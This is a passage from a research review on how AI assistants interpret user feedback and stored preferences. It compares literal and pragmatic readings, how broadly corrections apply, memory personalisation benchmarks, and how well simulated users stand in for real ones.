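| Pragmatically, assuming one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatically, assuming four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatically, inferring the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

One remark gave the listener about 45% of the benefit of complete knowledge when taken literally and 54% with the best pragmatic reading. The advantage of the pragmatic reading was smaller when the listener could also learn from experience. Literal advice reduced the loss by 1.91, and inferring the horizon reduced it by another 0.68.

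All of the pragmatic gain came from instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the listener that inferred the horizon gained an average of 0.423 over the literal listener, but on the 1,569 descriptions it lost 0.067.

### Why instructions gained and descriptions lost

A tourist who takes the instruction "take the spotted red one" literally picks that kind of mushroom where it grows and otherwise picks at random. A pragmatic listener also considers what else was in the patch. If the alternatives were a solid red mushroom and a spotted blue one, the instruction suggests that spots are good and that red is better than blue, which helps the listener choose in every later patch.

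A literal reading can also keep a listener from making better choices. In 57% of the instructions, participants named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, such as a solid green one. A literal listener given that instruction has to keep taking solid green mushrooms even after it has learned that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

A description already applies to every patch, so there is less to infer. The pragmatic listener did worse than the literal one because its model of the speaker was wrong. In that model, a guide says whatever earns the tourist the most, whether or not it is true. Such a guide might claim that spots are worth 2 to make sure the tourist takes the spotted mushroom. But the participants almost always gave the true value. When one of them said "spotted is +1", the pragmatic listener still assigned a high probability to +2 and so discarded accurate information.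 An assistant makes the same mistake if a user asks for "about 100 words" and it writes 150 because it assumes she was exaggerating.

In the robot game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, where they raised the score from 40.6 to 58.2. The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the game, the literal program often misinterpreted descriptions because teachers left out whether the thing they named was good, whereas in the mushroom experiment the menu made every description complete. A pragmatic reading can recover only what a literal one misses, so it has less to add when the feedback is more explicit.

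### Assuming the speaker was thinking ahead

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated a listener that misjudges the speaker's horizon. The speaker considered only the patch in front of her, while the listener assumed horizons of 1 to 10. When the listener assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had, it generalised too far and did worse than a literal listener.

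Suppose the guide recommends a spotted red mushroom because it is the best in a poor patch. A listener that thinks she chose her words for many patches will wrongly conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, but they are worth 1 and spotted green ones are worth 3. An assistant makes the same kind of error about scope when it takes a quick fix to one summary as a lesson about all summaries.

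A listener can also be too cautious. In the experiment with people, the listener that always assumed four patches averaged 0.91, and the one that always assumed a single patch averaged 0.83. Only about a third of the remarks were for tourists visiting one patch, so most guides had later patches in mind. Which error does more harm depends on how often people intend their feedback to apply beyond the current case, and the researchers fixed that proportion when they designed the experiment.

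### The case for the literal reading

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* and the mushroom studies belong to a line of work that favours pragmatic listeners. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues that learners can draw stronger conclusions faster when people teach deliberately and the learners expect them to, and that robots could take part in this kind of teaching too.

Milli and Dragan asked what happens if the person isn't teaching. In their example, a robot is allowed to drive on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also drive on the grass by watching a person walk to her goal. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

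Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 33%, while a robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero. If she was just walking, the second robot has ruled out the grass without good reason, because she would have taken the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed.

Their proof needs only three comparisons. Write $V$ for the payoff that the person and the robot share. The first subscript shows whether the person is a teacher (t) or an ordinary person (o), and the second shows which of the two the robot was designed for:

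$$V_{tt}\ge V_{to}\ge V_{oo}\ge V_{ot}$$

The first inequality holds because the robot that expects teaching is by definition the best robot for a teacher. The middle one holds because the teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot and does at least as well as if she hadn't. The last holds because the literal robot is the best robot for an ordinary person. So the literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching does with an ordinary person.

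This makes the literal robot safer in the worst case, but it can do worse on average. For example, payoffs of 90, 60, 55 and 50 satisfy the inequalities. With these payoffs, the literal robot always gets at least 55, while the robot that expects teaching can get as little as 50. But if half of all people teach, the robot that expects teaching averages 70 and the literal robot averages 57.5. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gaps between payoffs or the share of people who teach, and a designer needs both to choose between the robots.

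Milli and Dragan's data from people supported the pragmatic reading less than these numbers do. Sixty people crossed grids with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or lost them points. Some knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. The robot then inferred which colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the one that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

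The researchers suspected that some of the teachers had not really taught. Only 70% of them fit the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary person. When the researchers simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result, since 90% would still have beaten the literal robot. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

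### Terse speakers and explicit ones

Naszádi and colleagues tested speakers and listeners with different amounts of pragmatic reasoning in a simulated guessing game. The speaker names one picture's colour, shape or both, and is penalised for each word. The listener has to pick the right picture. Suppose the pictures include a red circle and only one square, which is also red. "Red" then probably means the circle, because the speaker could have identified the square by saying "square".

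One speaker expected a literal listener and so was more explicit, using an average of 1.24 words when there were four other pictures to rule out. The other expected a pragmatic listener and left more out, using an average of 1.09 words in the same setting. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the listeners identified correctly.

| Listener | Explicit speaker | Terse speaker |
|---|---|---|
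| Literal | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| Pragmatic | 85.6 | 81.2 |

Pragmatic reasoning improved results with the terse speaker by only 0.7 points. The explicit speaker's extra words added 4 to 5 points for either listener, partly because the listeners had not learned the vocabulary perfectly and a second word gave them another chance to understand. In this game, getting people to be a little more explicit would help more than improving the listener's reasoning.

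The result was different when the listeners had to learn the language from the speaker. After learning from the terse speaker, a listener that reasoned about the speaker during training reached 83.2%, compared with 79.1% for a literal listener. Both did better when they learned from the explicit speaker. An assistant that trains on short, careless feedback may therefore need a model of the user more than an assistant that only interprets such feedback.

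The mismatches in this study are fairly harmless. The pragmatic listener assumes the explicit speaker, so it never overestimates how much reasoning a speaker has done. Overestimating it hurt the listeners in the mushroom simulation and in Milli and Dragan's grids.

### Staying uncertain about the speaker

A listener doesn't have to settle on one kind of speaker. The mushroom listener that inferred the horizon considered several horizons at once and added up the results:

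$$L_1(w\mid u,s)\propto P(w)\sum_H P(H)\,S_1(u\mid w,s,H)$$

Here $s$ is the patch that the speaker can see. In the simulation, this listener avoided the losses that came from assuming too long a horizon, but drew more cautious conclusions. With people's remarks, it earned slightly more than the listener that knew the true horizon, 0.94 against 0.93. Participants did not follow the theory exactly, and sometimes advised a tourist with four patches as if there were only one.

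The same approach works for the user who added a paragraph. If the assistant can't tell whether she writes additions from scratch or pastes them from her notes, it can average the probabilities that an indifferent user would add the paragraph, 2% if writing and 15% if pasting, to get 8.5%. The probability that she wants detail is then $0.2/0.285$, or 70%. This is between the 91% and 57% the assistant would reach if it were sure of her habits, and her next edit could still change the conclusion.

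Milli and Dragan found no such benefit in their grid experiments. A model in which people teach with half of their moves predicted the participants' paths far better than either pure model, but it did not help a robot infer the safe colours more accurately. The results may differ partly because a guide's choice between an instruction and a description reveals her horizon, while a few steps on a grid reveal little about whether someone is teaching.

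They also showed that a model can be better at predicting people's behavior and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their example, adapted to edits, has nine users. Three want brevity, and two of them delete a paragraph while the third rewrites one. The other six want detail, and four of them add a paragraph while two rewrite one. One model of the users has all these frequencies right. Another wrongly predicts that users who want detail mostly rewrite.

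Only the three rewrites are ambiguous. If the assistant starts from even odds, the accurate model leaves it undecided about each of them. The inaccurate model gives a two-thirds probability that the user wants detail, which happens to be the correct share. The probability it assigns to the true wants of all nine users is $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or 0.148, compared with $(1/2)^3$, or 0.125, for the accurate model. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

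The even starting odds in this example are wrong, because twice as many of these users want detail as want brevity. The inaccurate model's mistake happens to cancel that error. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would also reach two-thirds. An assistant therefore needs a good estimate of how common each preference is as well as a good model of how people edit.

*PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) traces many misunderstandings to this starting point. The paper's system turns questions into database queries. A user who asks which products a company sells may expect a list of names, while the system tends to show every column in the table. She doesn't know this, so she sees no need to be more specific. Similarly, if only one user in five wants brevity, a deleted paragraph raises the probability that this user wants it to 33%, not 67%.

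Their remedy is a system that generates a range of possible queries, groups those that return the same results, and asks the user the question that should narrow the options most. Twelve people tried it, and it helped them notice interpretations they had not thought of. Answering takes the user some effort, however, so a system needs to judge when a question is worth asking.

### Language models with an unreliable speaker

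All the experiments with literal and pragmatic listeners used small, controlled tasks. The mushroom guides had 25 possible remarks, and the robot in the grids had eight possible answers. The model's speaker calculation compares each remark with every alternative, which Naszádi and colleagues note becomes intractable with a larger vocabulary. Users' critiques and edits aren't limited to a fixed set of options as the remarks and answers in these experiments were.

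A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares literal and pragmatic readings of edits or critiques given to a language model. CIPHER and PROSE prompt a model to infer a user's preferences from her changes, but they don't estimate what else she could have done or how much effort it would have taken. Outside of feedback, there is some evidence that models can learn to consider alternatives. *PragReST* (2026) trains them to contrast what a speaker said with what she could plausibly have said instead, and reports fewer overly literal interpretations.

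The closest recent test, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), concerns instructions. It had language models build structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks". The natural guess, that the missing detail matches the previous structure, was always right for Pia but right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw what the speaker had wanted.

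The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025 and since superseded. With Pia, the models made the natural guess in 89% to 98% of cases. With Lisa, the rates were still 79% for GPT-5.1, 70% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude, which matched Claude's rate with Pia. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Their ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions were lower by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude.

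In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each question, so asking was better than guessing when the chance of guessing right was below 75%. The best strategy was to ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia. The table shows the average number of questions to each speaker and the share of structures the models built correctly.

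| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models treated the two speakers very differently. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest loss of confidence in Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. Gemini asked Pia almost as often as Lisa and lost nearly 60 points by asking unnecessary questions. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, about half of the human participants typed questions even though nobody answered them. These participants asked questions in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's.

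Remaining uncertain about a speaker therefore helps only if it changes what the listener does. The models also misjudged what was wrong with Lisa's instructions. They commented afterwards that she left out information more often than Pia, although both had left out the same amount.

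## How far should one piece of feedback reach?

An assistant that understands a piece of feedback still has to decide where to apply it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) open their paper *RLVF* (reinforcement learning from verbal feedback) with the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". If the assistant also leaves emojis out of a birthday message to the user's sister, it has ignored a condition the user stated.

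People often don't say when their feedback applies. If a user types "no emojis, please" under a draft to her boss, she might mean emails to her boss, all work emails or everything the assistant writes, and the assistant has to infer which. Even "no emojis in emails to my boss" would be incomplete, because she probably doesn't want them in an email to her boss's boss either.

Anyone can check whether the birthday message follows what the user wrote. She didn't say how broadly "no emojis, please" should apply, so the assistant has to judge what someone in her position would want. Studies of overgeneralisation differ in whether they test a model's ability to follow stated feedback or to judge its scope when the user hasn't specified it.

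### Training on where the feedback doesn't apply

Stephan and colleagues seem to have been the first to study the problem systematically. An assistant could simply keep every piece of feedback in its prompt, but the list grows with each remark, and the model has to work out every time which items apply. They wanted to fine-tune a model on a single sentence of feedback instead. Their method is called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), and it produces its own training data:

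1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests where the feedback might matter and writes in-scope prompts for each, to which the feedback applies.
2. GPT-4 also writes near-scope prompts, which look similar but should get the same answers as before.
3. The researchers add out-of-scope prompts, picked at random from a public dataset.
4. The model answers all the prompts in its usual way. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

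One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python questions with a code snippet and no explanation. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near-scope because it mentions Python but a snippet would not answer it. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope.

Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in-scope})+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out-of-scope})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near-scope})$$

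The DPO term uses the revised answers as preferred and the originals as rejected. The two SFT terms train the model to keep giving its old answers everywhere else, and the developer sets their weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

Misra and colleagues needed the balance equation to connect users' edits to the Bradley–Terry model. Here the connection follows from how C3PO makes the pairs. If $\pi^-$ is the model answering normally and $\pi^+$ is the model revising for the feedback, the pairs fit the Bradley–Terry formula with reward

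$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}$$

When DPO's setting $b$ is 1, the ideal result is a model that writes what it would have written if asked to revise, without needing the request. This result assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent draws, although each revision started from the answer it is paired with.

### A hundred pieces of feedback

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these themselves and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They compared C3PO with putting the feedback in the prompt, with SFT on the revised answers, and with DPO on the in-scope pairs alone. They also tested two baselines meant to limit the side effects. One had the prompted model first reason about whether the feedback applied, and the other added the model's original answers to out-of-scope prompts to the SFT data.

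In the table, adherence measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the old ones on in-scope prompts, with a maximum of 1. Change elsewhere is the average size of the shift, in either direction, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and is ideally 0. GPT-4 scored most of the feedback, and simple rules scored 14 items, such as limits on length.

| Method | Adherence | Change elsewhere |
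|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT on revised answers and old answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Across the existing methods, the better a model complied with a piece of feedback, the more its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply. Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the best adherence but nearly the worst side effects, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. Having the model reason first roughly halved the side effects but reduced adherence by 40%. C3PO balanced adherence and side effects much better.

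Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with prompting, at comparable adherence. Their scores show a larger reduction, from 0.503 to 0.150, which is a relative drop of 70%, or 35 points on the scale. But adherence also fell by about a sixth, which is a real drawback for a user who wants the assistant to do as she asked.

DPO on the in-scope pairs alone did worst overall. C3PO used the same pairs along with examples of where not to change, and the resulting model followed the feedback much better, so the added examples also helped the model change where it should. They may have prevented the kind of general damage that DPO seems to have caused in Misra and colleagues' experiments on summaries.

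In a small further test, the researchers trained a separate weight change for each of two pieces of feedback, then added the two changes together. Across ten pairs, the combined model followed each piece about as well as a model trained on that piece alone, with no extra side effects. A user might therefore be able to add remarks one at a time without retraining on all of them, though nobody has shown that this works for as many as fifty remarks.

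### The user doesn't draw the boundary

With C3PO, the user writes one sentence of feedback, and GPT-4 decides what it covers without showing her the decision. If she asks for no emojis in emails to her boss, and GPT-4 treats emails to her boss's boss as near-scope (related to the feedback but not covered by it), training teaches the model to keep using emojis in them.

The evaluation could not have detected such a mistake, because GPT-4 also generated the near-scope and in-scope test prompts. A model that learned GPT-4's boundary exactly would score well even if the user would have drawn it elsewhere. All 100 pieces of feedback were also written to apply only in some contexts. The results are therefore good evidence that training can make a model follow a stated condition, but weak evidence that it can make a model infer one that the user left out.

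### Ignore, support or dominate

Assistants with memory face the missing condition all the time, because they store preferences such as "likes music with a strong rhythm" and meet them again beside an unrelated request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, RPEval, in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model has to decide how to use the preference:

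- Ignore it, for instance when the user with the rhythmic taste asks for something to fall asleep to.
- Let it support the answer, so that suggestions based on the preference appear beside general ones.
- Let it dominate, so that the whole answer follows the preference.

GPT-4.1 expanded 20 everyday scenarios into 100 and wrote short requests for them. For each request, it wrote preferences to fit each of the three labels. This produced 8,255 items, and the test set contained 953 after human checking. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions about a single preference.

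| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

The models were far worse at ignoring a preference that didn't apply than at using one that did, even though the prompt reminded them to judge whether it applied. When several preferences were stored, people handled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the models. In written answers, the models' usual mistakes were limiting suggestions to the stored preference and adding unnecessary suggestions based on it. They rarely left out a preference that mattered.

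Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. But with one preference, the weakest of the four models had the lowest score. The other three models fit the claim, but four models from different developers can't establish a trend.

The labels are also researchers' judgements about invented users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists, and some people may want drums at bedtime.

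### What the request gives away

To fix these errors, Feng and colleagues propose RP-Reasoner, which applies the rational speech act model to the user's request. It doesn't ask why she once expressed the preference. It asks whether she would have worded her present request this way if she wanted the preference applied:

$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P_{\text{user}}(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $m$ the stored preferences and $i$ a possible intent, such as "sleep music, whatever her usual taste". A language model can't supply these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner works with rankings:

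1. The model lists possible intents, each using the preferences in a different way.
2. For each intent, it imagines the request that a user with that intent would have made. Intents whose imagined request is closest to the real one rank highest. (The printed formula reverses this order, presumably by mistake.)
3. It also ranks the intents by how plausible they are given the stored preferences alone.
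4. It adds the two ranks, picks the intent with the best total and breaks ties at random.

Most people asking for sleep music don't want a driving beat, so a user who did would probably have said so. If she asks only for sleep music, her usual taste probably doesn't apply.

When several preferences were stored, RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 6.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the other 76%, it still misused or missed at least one preference.

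Feng and colleagues also tested the method on failures from a commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. It got every preference right in 73% of those cases. A plain prompt reached 48%, so many of the failures could be fixed without a special method. Reminding the model to consider whether each preference applied lowered the figure to 13%.

### Jokes for the bank

Tests of newer models than those in RPEval found similar problems. For *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the preferences of invented users. Each user had five, such as emojis, a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo". The assistants then wrote formal messages on the users' behalf to 39 kinds of recipient. In one loan application, an assistant addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard".

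Three annotators had to agree on whether each preference suited each message, so the benchmark contains only clear cases. The table gives the percentages of unsuitable and suitable preferences that the models applied. The last two columns are for a prompt with an instruction to use only what suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, prompted | Suitable, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
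| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 12.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 21.5 | 86.6 |

All the models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so poor recall doesn't explain the errors. Yoon and colleagues argue that personalisation increases or decreases as a whole, because across all ten models they tested, those that applied more suitable preferences also applied more unsuitable ones. The four models in the table don't fit that account well, because they applied suitable preferences about equally often, yet Gemini applied unsuitable ones twice as often as GPT-5.2.

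The extra prompt also helped a lot here, whereas a reminder made results worse on Feng and colleagues' commercial cases. This may be because formal letters have clear conventions. A model that reasons before answering can infer that jokes don't belong in a letter to a bank, but there is no such convention for whether a love of rhythm should affect a playlist.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *PersistBench* on whether memories from one area of life, such as school, affect answers about another, such as health. The median model failed on 53% of items. GPT-5.2 failed on 4%, far below its 41% in *BenchPreS*. One possible explanation is that models treat a stored fact about someone's schooling as information but treat "prefers emojis" as an order. The *PersistBench* percentages overstate how often users would notice a problem, because the researchers searched for items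 that make models fail and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad.

Systems that retrieve memories by similarity can also return irrelevant ones. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems returned entries even for questions unrelated to anything stored. CIPHER would do the same because it always retrieves the nearest past contexts, however distant they are.

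Some questions resemble a stored preference without calling for it, so a stricter threshold would not be enough. If our note-taker asks when printers began using bullet points, her preference for bullets closely matches the question but has no bearing on the answer. On such questions, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding needless personalisation. With memory, it scored between 37 and 59, depending on which of four memory systems it used.

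### Whether users mind

In these benchmarks, someone other than the user decides when a preference applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the person's memories and one without.

People preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. When the prompt allowed memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the answer with memories slightly more often, 43.3% against 40.6%. The researchers had picked pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so the figures don't describe ordinary use, where many answers would hardly change.

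Automatic judges chose personalised answers much more often than people did. On pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant on these judges' verdicts would probably make it apply preferences more widely than its users want.

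### Having to say it again

An assistant can also be too cautious about scope. If our note-taker asks for bullets and gets them only in that one summary, she has to ask again next time. Let $p$ be the probability that a preference applies, $e$ the harm of applying it wrongly and $r$ the harm of leaving it out wrongly. Applying it is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{e}{e+r}$$

How cautious the assistant should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If unwanted bullet points annoy a user as much as missing ones, the assistant should use them whenever she is more likely than not to want them. If an unwanted emoji in a letter to a court is 20 times as bad as a missing one, the assistant should be about 95% sure that she wants one before adding it.

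Pulipaka and colleagues tested a uniformly strict system that gave models only memories closely matching the request. The average rate of leaks between areas of life fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which models failed to use relevant memories properly rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model selected the memories instead, leaks fell only to 31%, and failures to use relevant memories properly rose from 19% to 27%.

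Some evidence suggests that people end up repeating themselves. In a survey of 12 heavy users for *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), one wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The survey question was specifically about corrections that people had retyped, so the results can't show how common this is. *PersonaForge* (2026) sorted some 12,000 user corrections from sessions with AI agents, and lost context was by far the largest category, with about 7,000. That category may include forgotten facts and files as well as preferences.

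Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the problem directly in *TellOnce*. From 32 very long transcripts of people working with coding agents, they collected cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models new tasks where such preferences applied, without restating the preferences. The models followed them in 31.6% of checks with no memory and 42.5% with Mem0, which stores and retrieves past interactions.

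Placing every rule in the prompt raised this to 55.0%, and placing only the relevant rules there gave 54.0%. So even an assistant that knew the right scope would often have failed. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than the task. The test checked only preferences that applied, so an agent would have lost nothing by also following rules where they didn't apply.

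### Rules with conditions and exceptions

TellOnce turns each correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions that concern only the current task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the meaning or scope is unclear. Where it can, it also prepares an automatic check. A language model writes examples that comply with the rule, examples that violate it and examples to which it doesn't apply, and the system uses the check only if the check classifies all of them correctly. The examples to which the rule doesn't apply serve a similar purpose to C3PO's near-scope prompts. If an agent later fails the check, the system can block the action or ask for a revision.

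Scoped rules with checks raised compliance in the coding test to 70.1%. The checks may account for most of that gain, because the same rules without the added structure and checks did no better than the full list.

In tests with simulated users and GPT-5.6 Sol, TellOnce reduced preference violations to 39.2% on one set of tasks, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier memory system. On a set of travel-planning tasks, the figures were 12.6% and 15.6%, a difference well within the variation between users.

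As with C3PO, a language model decides how broadly to apply the user's feedback. Designers can avoid this by fixing the scope in advance. The academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) stores each correction for one workspace and tells the model to reuse the user's exact wording whenever it regenerates the text there. The correction can't affect other workspaces, so a user who wants it in another one has to enter it again.

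Users could also set the scope themselves. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes a memory that follows written instructions about what to learn from a conversation and what to ignore. But participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they often struggled to explain even what was wrong with an answer. Many users will probably not specify a scope, and a system as careful as TellOnce would then leave their correction inactive until they restated it more clearly.

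## Do the results hold for real people, and what does an unedited draft mean?

Most of the evidence that a program can learn a user's preferences from edits comes from simulated users. Gao and colleagues used human editors but assigned them a preference to work from. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' participants only compared finished texts, and the researchers say a full-scale human trial is still needed.

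A simulated user is easy to learn from because its preference is written in its prompt, in words that a language model understands well. If the prompt asks for bullets and brevity, the simulated user checks every draft for both, and it checks the 200th as carefully as the first. Our note-taker has no written preference to check against, and when she is tired on a Friday evening, she may accept any draft that has the dates right. Misra and colleagues' weak user is closer to her because it fixes only some faults, but it still picks them from a fixed list, and its effort doesn't drop over time.

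In many of these experiments, the same model plays both the assistant and the user. The two probably agree on what "playful language" looks like, so a correct description of the user's preference leads almost directly to a draft the user accepts. A real person may mean something else by the same words.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks that an AI agent carried out for them. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they showed little of people's frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more uniformly positive feedback than people did.

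In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users, including some behaviour that real users don't show.

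Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether a simulated user can stand in for a particular person. They invited back 530 people who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model;
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a version that also learned a short numerical code for each person;
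- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and earlier statements about how an AI should behave.

Across all trials, the simulated users ranked the four models almost as people did, with a correlation of at least 0.98. They were much worse at picking an individual's favourite model. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite in 40.1% of trials when it read that person's own four conversations, and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations instead. Guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

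Simulated users can therefore show roughly which method is better on average, but they are poor evidence that a method has learned what one person wants, which is what a preference description is meant to capture. Even on average, the simulated users who read people's conversations preferred the model trained on everyone's ratings, whereas people slightly preferred the personalised one.

The model with a description of the user in its prompt did worst. After the first answer, people chose it in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the standard model. Much of this gap seems to come from its shorter answers. The descriptions were based on demographics or on past ratings and conversations, so this wasn't a test of CIPHER or PROSE. But it shows that adding a plausible description of a person to the prompt can make that person like the answers less.

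The assumption that preferences stay fixed held up better. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements those participants had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected what they wanted. When given the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways. Giving simulated users a stable preference may be less of a problem than how consistently they act on it.

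### Ten summaries for children or managers

Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE, first with simulated users and then with people, for *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. In the simulation, GPT-4o summarised 20 Wikipedia articles and also played the user, who had to make each summary suitable for one audience, such as young children watching TV or busy managers. As in PRELUDE, the user revised only the drafts it had judged unsuitable.

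The researchers compared three assistants. One learned nothing, one had the last five edits in its prompt, and one kept a running list of inferred preferences. Each user wrote for the same audience throughout.

After a single round, both learning methods beat the assistant that didn't learn, and then they levelled off. Gröner and Chiou suggest that GPT-4o's revisions were so extreme and consistent that one example was enough. Learning didn't help much with summaries for managers, probably because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries already matched the preferences it attributes to managers.

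For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 76 adults in the United States. Each person rated ten summaries from 0 to 100 for how well they suited either children or managers, and revised them where necessary. The researchers asked people not to spend too long on each summary. After exclusions, 30 participants remained, with 9 in the group without learning, 13 in the group with past edits and 8 in the group with the running list.

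Only the group with the running list edited its last summary significantly less than its first. Gröner and Chiou doubt that the list caused the drop. Everyone in this group seemed to edit by cutting sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The extra inference step also made the pages load more slowly, and more people were excluded from this group than from the others. Those who remained may have been the people who cared least about the task. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the result, because people in the group without learning did not edit less towards the end.

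The researchers conclude that neither learning method helped people, which contradicts their simulation. With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There is stronger evidence that people edited differently from GPT-4o, which simulated the users. When revising summaries for children, GPT-4o rewrote the text to suit a child, while many people just shortened it. People's versions averaged 87.6 tokens, compared with 157.3 for GPT-4o's. They were also harder to read, scoring 63.6 on a standard readability scale, compared with 76.8 for GPT-4o's.

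The amount people edited a draft was also a poor guide to what they thought of it. The correlation between their ratings and edit distance was −0.32, so edit distance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in a person's ratings. Someone may do little to a bad draft because fixing it is too much work, or polish a good one because it is nearly right. Gao and colleagues measure success by the total amount of editing, so the bad draft would score better.

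### Eleven preferences from one shortened summary

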